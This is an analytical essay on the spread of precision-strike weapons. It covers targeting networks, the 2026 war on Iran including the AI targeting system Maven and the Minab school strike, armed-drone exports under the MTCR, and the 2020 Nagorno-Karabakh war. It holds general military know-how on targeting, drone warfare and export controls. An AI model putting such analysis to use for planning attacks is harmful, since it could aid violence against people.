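Soviet military writers worked out the theory of targeting networks in the early 1980s. They were worried by American experiments with Assault Breaker, a programme that combined an airborne radar that could spot tanks far behind the front with missiles that released guided submunitions over them. The Soviet writers called such a system a reconnaissance-strike complex. It consisted of precise munitions, sensors covering a wide area, and automated command and control fast enough to respond in near-real time. Marshal Ogarkov, the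 chief of the Soviet General Staff, wrote in 1984 that new conventional weapons would be nearly as effective as weapons of mass destruction. But the Soviet Union was as much as a decade behind the United States in the computers that such a system needed.

Targeting has to be fast when the target can move. Suppose a drone spots a lorry carrying a missile launcher. Someone has to recognise it, decide to attack, choose a weapon and pass on the lorry's position, and then the weapon has to get there. At 60 kilometres an hour, the lorry will be ten kilometres away after ten minutes, so each step has to be quick and a sensor has to keep tracking the lorry. An attack on a port or an airfield needs neither speed nor constant tracking, because the attacker can look up the target's position weeks in advance.

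Watts bases his classification on this difference. He calls a strike "long-range" if it depends on a near-real-time network, regardless of how far the munition flies. An American F-117 that bombed a telephone exchange in Baghdad in 1991 made a "short-range" strike, because intelligence staff had already identified the building and the pilot only had to find it, much as bomber crews did over Germany in the Second World War. A Reaper drone attacking a Taliban leader in Pakistan makes a "long-range" strike even though its bomb falls only a few miles, because its crew in Nevada sees the target by satellite link.

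In 1991 the United States had most of the parts of a targeting network but had not yet made them work together. Its aircraft had virtually no success against Iraq's mobile Scud missile launchers, even when nearby crews saw one fire. American special operations forces eventually built a real-time targeting capability while hunting al-Qaeda and Taliban commanders after 2001.

A state with guided munitions but no targeting network can therefore threaten fixed targets such as airfields, ports, refineries and headquarters. It will struggle to hit mobile launchers, ships in the open ocean or individual commanders. This seriously limits it against an enemy that can hide and move, but much less against a great power fighting far from home, which has to bring its aircraft and supplies through a few large bases.

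### Who acquired what

Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz tracked the worldwide spread of smart bombs between 1960 and 2017. Their study excludes other guided munitions such as missiles, as The Economist notes. This omission matters for small actors because a guided bomb requires an aircraft that can survive long enough to drop it, while a missile requires only a launcher. An actor with no useful air force may therefore have no smart bombs but still have accurate weapons. Iran and Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group it supports, have both relied mainly on missiles and rockets.

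Horowitz and Schwartz (2024), in *To compete or strategically retreat?*, measure the wider system by recording eight components for each country from 1980 to 2017: ballistic missiles, cruise missiles, bombers, fighter aircraft, submarines, satellites, precision-guided munitions, and assets for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. The system spread slowly, although many international relations theorists would have expected other states to copy it quickly after its success in the Gulf War.

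They explain the slow spread by the strength of each state's rivals. A state whose rivals have very little of this capability has no urgent need to build its own. If its rivals are moderately capable, more investment may let it match them or pull ahead. If they are far ahead, it has little hope of catching up and is better off spending its money on something else. Capability should therefore be highest in states with moderately capable rivals. In the data, these states have more than double the capability of states whose rivals are very weak or very strong.

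The pattern is striking, but its cause is harder to establish because rivals arm in response to each other. Two middling powers that do so will each appear in the data as a moderately capable state with a moderately capable rival, whatever made them start. The result also holds for broader measures that closely track general military strength, so it may reflect how states arm in general rather than anything particular to precision strike. Still, the argument makes good sense for a small state facing a great power, because such a state cannot build a rival system of satellites and bombers and should look for a cheaper way to cause trouble.

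### Why the American lead lasted

The American near-monopoly on long-range precision strike that Watts described still held in 2013, more than two decades after the Gulf War. By contrast, the Soviet Union had ended the American monopoly on the atomic bomb in four years. In the early 1990s many American analysts had assumed that other countries would soon have long-range precision strike too.

His first explanation is that few other states needed long-range precision strike. The United States had commitments worldwide and was fighting two long wars against enemies who hid. Russia had the technical ability to build such a system, but after the Cold War it lacked the money and a pressing reason, since its wars were close to home. Britain and France also had the ability but chose not to pay for one.

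His second explanation is that targeting networks are difficult to integrate. Munitions, wide-area sensors, navigation satellites and command systems all have to work together in combat, against targets that are trying to hide. Andrew Krepinevich, who wrote the Pentagon's assessment of this change in warfare, judged in 1993 that integrating the networks would be the hardest part, and that proved true over the next twenty years.

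The National Interest's *Precision Strike*, a shorter version of Watts's argument, adds that guidance made accuracy independent of distance, but price still rose with range. A long-range air-launched cruise missile cost more than fifty times as much as a JDAM. Watts wrote in 2007 that since the Cold War only the United States had been able to afford a satellite navigation system that gave high-quality positions worldwide.

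Difficulty and cost fit the capacity view well. Lack of need fits none of the three views neatly, and it means that a long delay is not always a sign of inability. The Soviet Union failed to master the aircraft carrier, but France went without a global strike network because it had no use for one that justified the expense.

### The forecast for short-range weapons

Watts expected guided rockets, artillery shells, mortar rounds and missiles to spread more widely if they needed no elaborate network. Russia had restored its navigation satellites in 2011, and China and Europe were building theirs, so accurate positions would soon be available from several sources. Prices were falling too. The US Army was developing a guidance kit for ordinary artillery shells at a target price of under $3,000. At 30 kilometres, half of all unguided shells land more than 260 metres from the aim point, and the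 kit cut that distance to 30 metres.

At least ten countries were producing such weapons, among them Israel, India, South Korea and Iran, and Watts thought many would sell to anyone who could pay. He predicted that the weapons would spread widely and quickly over the next decade, even to countries that could not make them, and that some would eventually reach groups such as Hezbollah and al-Qaeda. Two years earlier, Mahnken (2011) had gone further in *Weapons*, arguing that precision weapons were already reaching other states and non-state actors, and that this would considerably reduce America's ability to project power.

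Hezbollah was ahead of Watts's forecast. In July 2006 it hit an Israeli warship, the *Hanit*, with an anti-ship missile from Iran, killing four sailors. It also used guided anti-tank missiles against Israeli armour in that war. Its use lag for guided anti-ship weapons was 63 years, counted from the sinking of the *Roma*, but this depended more on when Iran supplied the missile than on anything Hezbollah had to learn or build. Al-Qaeda, which had no comparable patron, never assembled a comparable arsenal. The supplier view explains this difference better than the other two views.

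In its war with Israel from October 2023 to November 2024, Hezbollah used guided anti-tank missiles against Israeli posts and surveillance equipment along the border, which were mostly fixed and within sight. Israel had a dense targeting network over a small area. This let it find and kill Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, and many of his commanders, and destroy a large part of the group's missile stock, while Hezbollah had no means of doing anything similar to Israel.

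Iran has also mostly struck fixed targets. In January 2020 it fired ballistic missiles at Al Asad, an air base in Iraq housing American troops. The missiles hit the base and killed nobody, partly because the troops had warning and took shelter, but more than a hundred suffered brain injuries. In April 2024 Iran sent more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel, and Israel and its partners stopped nearly all of them. An attack that October with around 200 ballistic missiles was more successful. Some thirty landed on Israel's Nevatim air base, though the base kept operating.

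Watts argued in 2007 that an attacker seldom finds it hard to fire enough guided weapons at once for one or two to get through. The April 2024 attack is evidence against this, at least for slow weapons facing a well-prepared coalition, but the October attack supports it. The number of hits is a poor measure of an attack's effect, though, because a missile that gets through to a large air base may only crater a taxiway.

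The strongest evidence for Watts's forecast comes from the American and Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Nearly nine months later, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reported that Iran was still striking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers that ventured through the Strait of Hormuz, which was effectively under blockade. Although tankers move, they are far easier to find than an aircraft carrier in the open ocean because they have to pass through a narrow strait beside Iran's coast. In 1993, the Pentagon's planners had described this kind of enemy as a "street fighter state", one that could not compete with the American network but would combine some precision weapons with unconventional methods and accept disproportionate punishment.

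Iran is a second-tier supplier with its own missile factories, a large territory and a coast on one of the world's main oil routes. A small state that had to import every missile would find it harder to keep up such a campaign, because its stock would run down and its seller might not send more.

### What Maven added in 2026

The same war showed how quickly a great power's network could help strike targets by then. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) cites the *Washington Post* for the figure of more than 1,000 targets reportedly struck in the first 24 hours. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 in 38 days.

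The American effort centred on the Maven Smart System, software from the US company Palantir. Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to sort through drone footage automatically. By 2026 it combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. Commanders could use it to list targets of a given type, such as missile batteries, and rank them by importance. It then identified the unit best placed to attack a target and proposed a route and a munition. After the strike it processed the damage reports and produced a new list, all within minutes. Since late 2024 it had also included Anthropic's AI model, Claude. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said it replaced eight or nine separate systems.

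Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded American forces in the region, said that AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* adds that threat warnings reached cockpits in two or three seconds, down from twenty or thirty minutes. Maven is also the tool of a very large organisation, with more than 100,000 people using it by September 2026, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

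It is hard to tell how much of the first day's total was due to Maven. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) explains that the United States keeps lists of fixed targets, compiled by analysts over decades, and that AI mostly helps with unknown or moving ones. Much of the opening attack could have come from those lists, and the attack also required ships, aircraft and a stock of missiles that hardly any other country has. The first day's strikes also hit Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, which is better evidence of what the network contributed, because a person may be at a known location only briefly.

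Speed did not bring a conclusive victory. By July Cooper was reportedly telling the Pentagon and the White House that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, while Iran kept fighting. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". If the effect lag ends when a follower can strike a thousand targets in a day, nobody is close to catching up with the United States, but Iran kept tankers out of the strait without matching that number.

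### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the war, American cruise missiles hit a girls' primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor reports that 156 civilians died, 120 of them children, and other counts are 170 or more.

The school was a fixed target, which is supposed to be the easy kind, and the missiles hit where officers had aimed them. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reconstructs how the targeting went wrong. The building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Between 2013 and 2016 the Iranians fenced it off from the base, opened separate entrances and painted the walls in bright colours. Commercial satellite images showed these changes, but the Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the building as military. Officers at Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, reportedly drew up the coordinates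 from that label without checking it against recent images.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that an American analyst had noticed the change and written a note about it in 2019. The note never reached the people choosing targets. It sat in a system with no connection to the main military intelligence database.

Accounts differ on how far AI was to blame. In March officials told the *New York Times* that human error was more likely the cause, and Albergotti's sources blamed the analysts who maintained the target lists. By September, Pentagon investigators had listed over-reliance on AI among the causes, along with poor intelligence and old images, according to CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员* (2026), a Chinese state television summary of American press reports. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated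 or inconsistent data. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in the intelligence. Human error and over-reliance on AI are compatible explanations, since people made the original mistake and then trusted software to catch it. The Pentagon had still not published its findings in late November.

American forces made similar mistakes before they had Maven. In 1999 they bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because of an old map, and *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) describes a 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people. Minab was therefore not a new kind of failure. But *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence for the claim that Maven had made targeting more accurate or reduced harm. A faster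 network also leaves reviewers less time for each target, and even if the error rate stays the same, more strikes per day will mean more wrong ones.

### Networks on loan

Other states are beginning to acquire their own targeting networks or use another country's. Israel has for years used AI systems called Gospel and Lavender to recommend targets close to home, which is much easier than recommending them across an ocean. The Washington Institute cites reports that Central Command used a tool like Maven to help Saudi Arabia develop targets in its fight against the Houthis in Yemen. Central Command has also announced a joint military AI task force with the United Arab Emirates.

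An ally that borrows in this way depends on the patron's records as well as its continued goodwill. If a list supplied by Washington mislabels a building, an air force without its own satellites and analysts is less likely to notice the error than Central Command was at Minab.

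## Armed drones: did export limits slow their spread?

An armed drone is a reusable uncrewed aircraft that releases weapons. It carries both the camera that finds a target and the missile that hits it, so it works as a small targeting network. Its crew can follow a lorry or a person for hours before firing. This made armed drones attractive to states that could never afford the American system of satellites and bombers. For the first decade, however, those states had almost nowhere to buy them. According to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), the United States and Israel dominated the military drone market and used that position to regulate the spread of drones until China, Turkey and Iran began to sell them.

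### From the Predator to the TB2

The American Predator drone first fired a missile in combat in Afghanistan in October 2001. Israel was probably the next country to use armed drones, reportedly from about 2004, though its military censor barred the press from saying so until 2022. Britain received Reapers, the Predator's larger successor, in 2007 and first fired a weapon from one in 2008.

China was the first supplier to sell armed drones widely. *Drone Transfers Data*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), shows that China exported 181 drones to 13 countries between 2008 and 2018, including 163 that could carry out strikes. The United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Egypt, all established customers for American weapons, bought 57 per cent of the total. China also sold to states without close ties to Washington.

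Turkish forces began using the TB2, made by the Turkish company Baykar, for strikes in 2016. Within about three years Baykar began exporting it, first to Qatar and Ukraine and then to Azerbaijan, whose 2020 war made the aircraft famous. Six countries acquired military drones for the first time in 2022, and all six bought TB2s, according to JNS's *Israel the world leader in kamikaze drone sales study finds*, a news report on the CNAS data.

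| State | Main supplier | Had armed drones by | First publicly known strike | Ownership lag (years) | Use lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | United States | 2007 | 2008 | 6 | 7 |
| Nigeria | China | 2014 | 2016 | 13 | 15 |
| Iraq | China | 2015 | 2015 | 14 | 14 |
| France | United States | 2019 | 2019 | 18 | 18 |
| Ukraine | Turkey | 2019 | 2021 | 18 | 20 |
| Ethiopia | China, Turkey, Iran | 2021 | 2021 | 20 | 20 |
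| Kyrgyzstan | Turkey | 2021 | 2022 | 20 | 21 |
| Djibouti | Turkey | 2022 | 2025 | 21 | 24 |

Some of these states may have carried out earlier strikes in secret, so the use lags are upper limits. Surprisingly, Nigeria and Iraq used armed drones before France did. France had been flying unarmed Reapers since about the start of 2014, but its government decided to arm them only in 2017, so much of its long lag was due to its own politics.

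The number of armed drone owners grew slowly and then quickly. *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation* (Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2016) put the number at almost a dozen. *Armed Drone Proliferation* (Cole, 2025), which uses data from the campaign group Drone Wars UK, put it at 48 by March 2025. Cole counts medium-altitude, long-endurance drones, the class that includes the Predator and the TB2. The two counts may use slightly different definitions, but about three-quarters of the 2025 owners seem to have acquired armed drones since 2016.

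The 48 states with armed drones are still only a quarter of the world's states. More than 23 years after the first Predator strike, the median state had none, so the median ownership lag is longer than 23 years, regardless of the average among buyers.

Much higher figures for "countries with drones" mostly include countries without armed ones. *Drone Databook Update* (Gettinger, 2020) found at least 102 countries with active military drone programmes. Ninety of them had light drones and only 35 had heavy ones, the class that includes the TB2, and some of those heavy drones were unarmed. CNAS's *A World of Proliferated Drones* (2015) counted at least 30 countries and non-state actors with armed drones, but included those still developing them.

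### What the Missile Technology Control Regime restricts

The main international limit on drone exports is the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), an informal agreement among supplier states. It has no inspectors or penalties. The G7 countries set it up in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. It now has 35 members, including Russia, Turkey and India. China, Iran and Israel are not members, though Israel says it follows the rules.

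The Missile Technology Control Regime's strictest rules apply to Category I, which covers complete systems able to carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Members agree to a "strong presumption" that they will refuse to export these. Category II covers less capable systems, including some that can fly 300 kilometres with a smaller payload, and members decide on those case by case. The regime covers drones because an uncrewed aircraft could carry a nuclear warhead on a one-way flight. It also defines range as the distance of a one-way flight on full fuel, so almost any drone that can stay up all day passes the 300-kilometre mark, and its category usually depends on its payload.

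The Reaper can carry about 1,700 kilograms, which puts it well inside Category I. China's Wing Loong II has an advertised payload of 480 kilograms, just under the limit. The TB2 carries about 150 kilograms, so Turkey, though a member of the regime, could export it without going against the regime's presumption of refusal. The threshold made sense for nuclear warheads, but a missile that can destroy a tank may weigh less than 50 kilograms.

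American policy was stricter than the regime required. According to CNAS's *Proliferated Drones*, Washington restricted armed drones in particular, as well as the larger models in Category I. Close allies that could buy American fighter jets often had great difficulty buying armed drones, even though a fighter is the more powerful weapon.

The United States has since loosened its policy. In February 2015 the State Department published rules that allowed exports of armed drones under strict conditions. The first Trump administration let manufacturers sell them directly to foreign governments in 2018, and in July 2020 it announced that it would treat Category I drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres an hour, including the Reaper, as Category II. In January 2025 the Biden administration gave officials more room to approve Category I exports to close partners, and that September the second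 Trump administration said it would review large drones as it reviews crewed aircraft such as the F-16. The regime's thresholds did not change, but each member applies them for itself, so the United States could change its exports without the agreement of the other 34 members.

By the time of the 2020 change, Chinese and Turkish drones were already in use in several wars. An article in E-International Relations argues that the regime had helped China enter the market, and that loosening it would put still more drones on sale. Both claims can be true because a limit that binds only some sellers leaves customers for the others, and once those others are established, removing the limit adds a seller without removing any. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook (SIPRI, 2026) notes that existing export controls cover only parts of the threat and that no binding agreement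 deals specifically with armed drones.

### What happened to states that were refused

CNAS's *Proliferated Drones* concludes that American export limits did not significantly slow the spread of armed drones, because buyers could turn to China or Israel. The cases of four states that wanted American armed drones but did not get them show how long the alternatives took.

- **Turkey** asked to buy armed American drones in 2008, but Congress stood in the way. The TB2 fired a missile in a test in 2015 and Turkish forces used it in combat in 2016, about eight years after the request.
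- **Pakistan** wanted Predators, but in January 2010 Washington offered only unarmed surveillance drones. In September 2015 Pakistan carried out its first strike with the Burraq, a drone it had built, apparently with Chinese help. That was more than five years later.
- **Jordan** met with a refusal in 2014. It had Chinese CH-4s by about 2016, a delay of roughly two years.
- **The UAE** could get only an unarmed version of the Predator, which it agreed to buy in 2013. It acquired armed Chinese Wing Loongs at about the same time and was flying them from a base in Libya by 2016. The refusal may have cost it almost no time after 2013, though it had wanted an armed drone for longer than that.

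The delay shrank as other sellers appeared. Jordan could order armed drones from another country, whereas Turkey had needed to develop its own. Four cases are too few to prove a trend, and they leave out states that gave up after being refused. Italy asked the United States for permission to arm its Reapers in 2011, received it in November 2015, and was then slow to act on it. As a NATO member, Italy could hardly have bought from China instead, so American limits probably held back some allies for longer than they held back Jordan.

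Estimating how long the limits delayed these states means guessing when they would have had armed drones if the United States had sold them freely. Britain, the most favoured customer, got its first in 2007. If the Gulf states could have got theirs then too, the limits delayed them by roughly six to nine years. That estimate is probably too high, because American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan wanted more drones than they had, and foreign buyers would have had to wait. Some states also showed little interest until years of American strikes had shown that the drones were useful.

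CNAS's conclusion is therefore right about the years since roughly 2014 but too strong for the years before. Refusing to sell was effective while the United States and Israel were the only serious sellers, but once China was selling, it mostly changed who got the contract. Milner and Solstad's model predicts this change when the number of independent suppliers grows. The restrictions may also have shortened the period in which they were effective, since Turkey, once a would-be customer, became the leading exporter. JNS reports that the CNAS dataset, which runs from 1995 to September 2023, includes 47 transfers of armed drones by Turkey, 34 by China, 12 by the United States and 8 by Iran.

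### Which states acquire drones

*Droning On* (Fuhrmann and Horowitz, 2017), the first systematic study of how drones spread, tested whether a state's interests or its capacity better explained whether it acquired them. States with territorial disputes or a terrorism problem were more likely to seek drones, and a state's technological capacity strongly predicted whether it obtained the most advanced types.

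Fuhrmann and Horowitz also found that democracies and autocracies were both more likely to pursue armed drones than regimes that mixed features of the two. They suggest that drones appealed to democracies as a way to fight without risking their pilots' lives, and to autocrats as a way to keep force in the hands of a few trusted operators.

A later study, *Who's prone to drone?* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022), tracked only armed drones from 1994 to 2019 and again found that threats only partly explained their spread. From 1994 to 2010, a state's type of government made no significant difference. From 2011 to 2019, non-democracies were significantly more likely to pursue and obtain armed drones, which the study connects to China's arrival as a supplier. Autocracies had not suddenly become richer or better organised than democracies in 2011, so the change is good evidence for the supplier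 view. It is weaker evidence that American limits failed, because Washington might have refused many of the states that gained access, whatever its policy.

African states depended on suppliers in the same way. CNAS recorded 84 drone transfers to the continent, 51 of them between January 2020 and September 2023 and only 33 in the previous 25 years. African states had faced insurgencies long before 2020, but few sellers had offered them an affordable armed aircraft.

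### Whether a bought drone is worth much

Andrea and Mauro Gilli argued in *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* that the spread of drones would stall for reasons unrelated to export policy. They thought few states could build an advanced drone, for much the same reasons that few can build a stealth fighter, and that using one takes trained people, bases, communications links and satellites. They tested this on loitering munitions, surveillance drones and stealthy combat drones. Even the United States, Israel, Britain, Germany and France had struggled to produce or adopt some of these.

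In the early 2010s the US Air Force said it needed about 170 people to keep one Predator in the air round the clock, most of them on the ground maintaining it or studying its video. Gilli and Gilli concluded in *Are We Really Entering the Age of Drone Warfare?* that drone strikes "would still not proliferate". A companion article in The Diplomat, *Why Concerns Over Drone Proliferation Are Overblown* (2016), added that drones at the time were vulnerable to simple countermeasures, including rifle fire and off-the-shelf software.

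That forecast was wrong about strikes. Turkey and China did the manufacturing, and the TB2 also reduced the other demands on buyers. It cost around $5 million, a fraction of a Reaper's price. Its crew could fly it by radio from a nearby ground station, without a satellite link, which was enough for a government fighting inside its own borders. Baykar trained the buyers' crews. In late 2021 Ethiopia used Turkish, Chinese and Iranian drones against Tigrayan rebels advancing towards the capital. The rebels had few weapons that could reach the drones, and by the end of December they had retreated. Few observers doubt that the drones contributed to the retreat, though they were not the only cause.

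Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann had made a narrower forecast that held up better. They expected drones to be poor weapons against a state with working air defences but useful against terrorists and domestic opponents. Ukraine's experience fits the first half of that forecast. Its TB2s destroyed Russian vehicles in the first weeks of the 2022 invasion, while Russian air defences were in disarray, but Ukraine largely stopped using them for strikes at the front once Russia had organised those defences. Ethiopia and most of the other African buyers fit the second half. The effect lag for armed drones therefore depends on the enemy. It was about twenty years for a government fighting rebels without air defences, but no small state has sustained strikes with this kind of aircraft against a great power.

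Gilli and Gilli were more accurate about upkeep. Iraq bought its CH-4s to fight Islamic State, but in 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that only one of more than ten was fully fit to fly missions. Jordan put its CH-4s up for sale the same year, though both states still counted as owners. Michael Kreuzer's *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare – A Ten Year Review* compares a decade of wars with the predictions of adoption-capacity theory and finds that the most advanced, strategic drones have spread little, while simpler tactical ones have spread widely. On that reading, the capacity view correctly identified which aircraft would be hard to adopt, but critics of the drone scare underrated how much a small state could do with the easier ones.

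The spread of armed drones has also meant more mistakes and abuses. Cole points out that governments describe drone strikes as precise, yet many civilians die in them. In January 2022, an Ethiopian strike on a camp for displaced people in Dedebit, Tigray, killed more than 50.

### What the 2026 transfer figures reveal

Counting the drones exported gives a very different picture from counting the countries that own them. *SIPRI* (Δημητράτος, 2026), an article on the Greek defence site Onalert, reports the trade site Drone Front's tally of exports in SIPRI's database for 2022 to 2025. The United States exported 7,592 drones, 95 per cent of them to Ukraine, and Iran exported 6,800, 99 per cent of them to Russia. The two countries accounted for 86 per cent of the 16,822 drones exported worldwide. Turkey exported only 381, but to 28 countries.

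One-way attack drones and loitering munitions, which are destroyed when they strike, made up 97 per cent of the total, and this section does not count them as armed drones. SIPRI's *Sources and methods* classes them as missiles and counts a reusable drone as an aircraft if it weighs at least 150 kilograms when loaded. The remaining 3 per cent comes to about 500 reusable drones in four years. Roughly 220 of those, more than two-fifths, were Turkish TB2s, which made up 58 per cent of Turkey's sales.

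The ranking changes again when SIPRI weights each weapon by its production cost. *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025* (George, Djokic and colleagues, 2026) puts Iran's share of world exports in 2021–25 at 0.3 per cent and Turkey's at 1.8 per cent on this measure, which covers all major arms. Iran sold nearly eighteen times as many drones as Turkey, but its drones were cheap.

Large delivery volumes show where a war is using up drones, but they are almost no help in counting the states that own armed drones. Thousands of deliveries to Russia can add at most one owner, and Russia already had drones of its own. Turkey's 28 customers are not all new owners either, since some were buying more of what they had or adding to another supplier's aircraft. George and colleagues record that Sudan's army, for instance, received armed drones, armoured vehicles and transport aircraft from at least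 five states.

SIPRI counts only transfers from one party to another, so its figures exclude captured drones and those a state designs and builds for itself. The figures also record deliveries, not how many drones remain in service. American drone exports fell to 402 in 2025, from an average of about 2,400 a year over the previous three years, as aid to Ukraine shrank, but no country stopped owning drones as a result. Lost TB2s stay in the transfer record, so a state that lost its only two or three would look the same in the database as one with a working fleet.

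## Nagorno-Karabakh: what bought drones did for a small state

Nagorno-Karabakh is a mountainous region that other countries recognise as part of Azerbaijan. Armenian forces had held it and surrounding districts since a war that ended in 1994. Azerbaijan attacked on 27 September 2020 and had retaken much of the territory by 10 November, when Russia brokered a truce and sent some 2,000 peacekeepers. SIPRI puts the deaths in those 44 days at about 5,700. Neither country had a significant arms industry, so the war is a good test of whether a small state gets military results from the advanced weapons it buys.

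### What Azerbaijan bought, and when

Oil and gas paid for Azerbaijan's arsenal. In 2000 the two countries had similar defence budgets, $152 million for Armenia and $141 million for Azerbaijan. By 2020 Azerbaijan was spending $2.2 billion, three and a half times as much as Armenia. SIPRI estimates that Azerbaijan imported 8.2 times as many major arms as Armenia between 2011 and 2020. Russia was the largest supplier to both, providing 60 per cent of Azerbaijan's imports and 94 per cent of Armenia's. Israel provided 69 per cent of Azerbaijan's imports from 2016 to 2020. Turkey provided only 2.9 per cent over the decade, but that included the TB2 drone.

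Azerbaijan received the Harop, an Israeli loitering munition, around 2015 and reportedly used it in a four-day border war in April 2016. Israeli LORA ballistic missiles followed in 2018, and the TB2s came last. CSIS's *The Air and Missile War in Nagorno-Karabakh* cites reports that the TB2 sale took place as late as June 2020, and SIPRI counts at least five aircraft. If the June date is right, Azerbaijan was using the TB2 about three months after buying it and had won the war in less than five.

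| Weapon and buyer | Leader's first combat use | Ownership lag (years) | Use lag (years) | Effect lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TB2 armed drone, Azerbaijan | 2001 (American Predator) | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Harop loitering munition, Azerbaijan | About 2012 (American Switchblade) | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| Iskander ballistic missile, Armenia | 2008 (Russia, reportedly) | 8 | 12 | No comparable result |

All three lags are the same for the TB2, but the effect lag is debatable because the United States had mostly used its Predators against insurgents. Wearing down a regular army from the air is closer to what American crewed aircraft did to Iraq in 1991, and on that comparison Azerbaijan was 29 years behind. The Harop's lags are short because no great power had much of a lead in loitering munitions. The Switchblade is also a far smaller weapon than the Harop.

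Azerbaijan could use the TB2 so soon partly because Turkey supplied more than the aircraft. Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) list electronic warfare units, aircraft for finding targets, long-range artillery and skilled Turkish troops to operate the equipment. They add that, according to some sources, Turkish commanders oversaw the drone campaign, but those sources are Russian and Armenian, so the claim needs some caution. *The Role of Turkish Drones in Azerbaijan's Increasing Military Effectiveness*, an article in a Turkish journal, dates Turkey's shift from verbal to practical support to the border clashes at Tovuz in July 2020. If Turkish crews did much of the work, Azerbaijan relied on Turkey's organisational capital as well as its drones, and the lags measure how fast a patron could act.

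### How the drones fitted into the offensive

At the start of the war Azerbaijan flew old An-2 biplanes, converted to remote control, towards Armenian positions as bait. Armenian crews who switched on their radars to track the planes gave away their positions, and Azerbaijan then attacked them with loitering munitions and other weapons. A Turkish jamming system blinded radars that were still working.

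Accounts of how quickly this succeeded vary widely. The National's *Azerbaijan fixes up captured Armenian tanks from Nagorno-Karabakh war* quotes a former Armenian commander as saying that his side lost half its anti-aircraft equipment and 40 per cent of its artillery on the first morning. Azerbaijan's defence ministry claimed 61 air-defence targets by 7 October, but cut the total to 27 two days later.

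With the defences weakened, TB2s could circle well behind the front. They attacked some targets themselves and located others for artillery or loitering munitions. Most of their targets were some way from the fighting. Hecht (2022), in *Drones in the Nagorno-Karabakh War*, calculates that artillery made up 38 per cent of confirmed drone kills, lorries 28 per cent, and tanks and other armoured vehicles 22 per cent. CACI Analyst (2021) reports that by the third week Armenian units at the front were running short of ammunition and reinforcements were failing to reach them.

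Infantry still had to take the ground. Azerbaijan's first attacks failed to break through, and its troops suffered several more defeats before they won. The most important battle was for Shusha, a hilltop town whose fall led Armenia to accept the truce. About 400 Azerbaijani special forces marched for five days through forests and ravines to reach it. When they attacked, fog prevented the drones from helping them against the tanks of some 2,000 Armenian defenders. The special forces fought in the streets with portable anti-tank weapons, supported by artillery.

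### What the photographs show and miss

The best public count of equipment losses comes from Oryx (2020), a website whose volunteers list an item only if they have a photograph or video of it. The totals below cover equipment destroyed, damaged, abandoned or captured.

| Confirmed losses | Armenian side | Azerbaijan |
|---|---|---|
| All listed equipment | 1,676 | 243 |
| Tanks | 255 | 62 |
| Infantry fighting vehicles | 82 | 72 |
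| Towed artillery | 250 | 0 |
| Multiple rocket launchers | 84 | 2 |
| Surface-to-air missile systems | 39 | 1 |
| Lorries and light vehicles | 737 | 46 |

Oryx also records the cause of a loss where the footage shows it. By its count, TB2s destroyed about 85 of the 146 Armenian tanks that burned or blew up, occasionally with help from another weapon. Guided anti-tank missiles destroyed 23 and loitering munitions 13. TB2s also destroyed 19 air-defence missile systems, nearly all of them short-range, while loitering munitions hit 11, including parts of the long-range S-300. Armenia is confirmed to have destroyed only two TB2s.

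The same list is also evidence of a hard ground war. The two sides lost almost equal numbers of infantry fighting vehicles, which carry soldiers into an attack. Azerbaijan captured 796 of the 1,676 Armenian items, nearly half, which only troops on the ground could have done.

Photographic counts are biased towards drones because drones film their own attacks and howitzers do not. Hecht attributes 563 confirmed kills to drones, or 75 per cent of the destroyed equipment in his sample, but he warns that Azerbaijan published only its successes. Some TB2 videos may also show strikes by loitering munitions that the TB2 was only filming. The counts also favour the winner, because Azerbaijan held the battlefield afterwards and could photograph the equipment left there, while Armenia had few drones to film with.

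Early counts were especially lopsided. The Dupuy Institute's *Losses in latest Nagorno-Karabakh Conflict* (2020) recorded Oryx's figures on 2 November as 177 Armenian tanks lost and 26 Azerbaijani ones, a ratio of nearly seven to one. As more footage appeared, the ratio fell to about four to one. Even the later list leaves out shoulder-fired missiles, anti-tank missiles and loitering munitions, and it cannot include anything nobody photographed. For instance, Oryx confirms the loss of two of Armenia's modern Tor air-defence systems, but the former commander said that four of its six were destroyed.

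Deaths were much closer to even. Azerbaijan admitted at least 2,900 soldiers killed, and Armenia declared almost 4,000 dead and missing, less than one and a half times as many. Hecht also notes that 563 kills over 44 days is only 13 a day. If the Azerbaijani president's higher claims were true, he estimates, the rate was 22 a day, which is still far from overwhelming for a whole army.

### The case that drones let a small state buy air power

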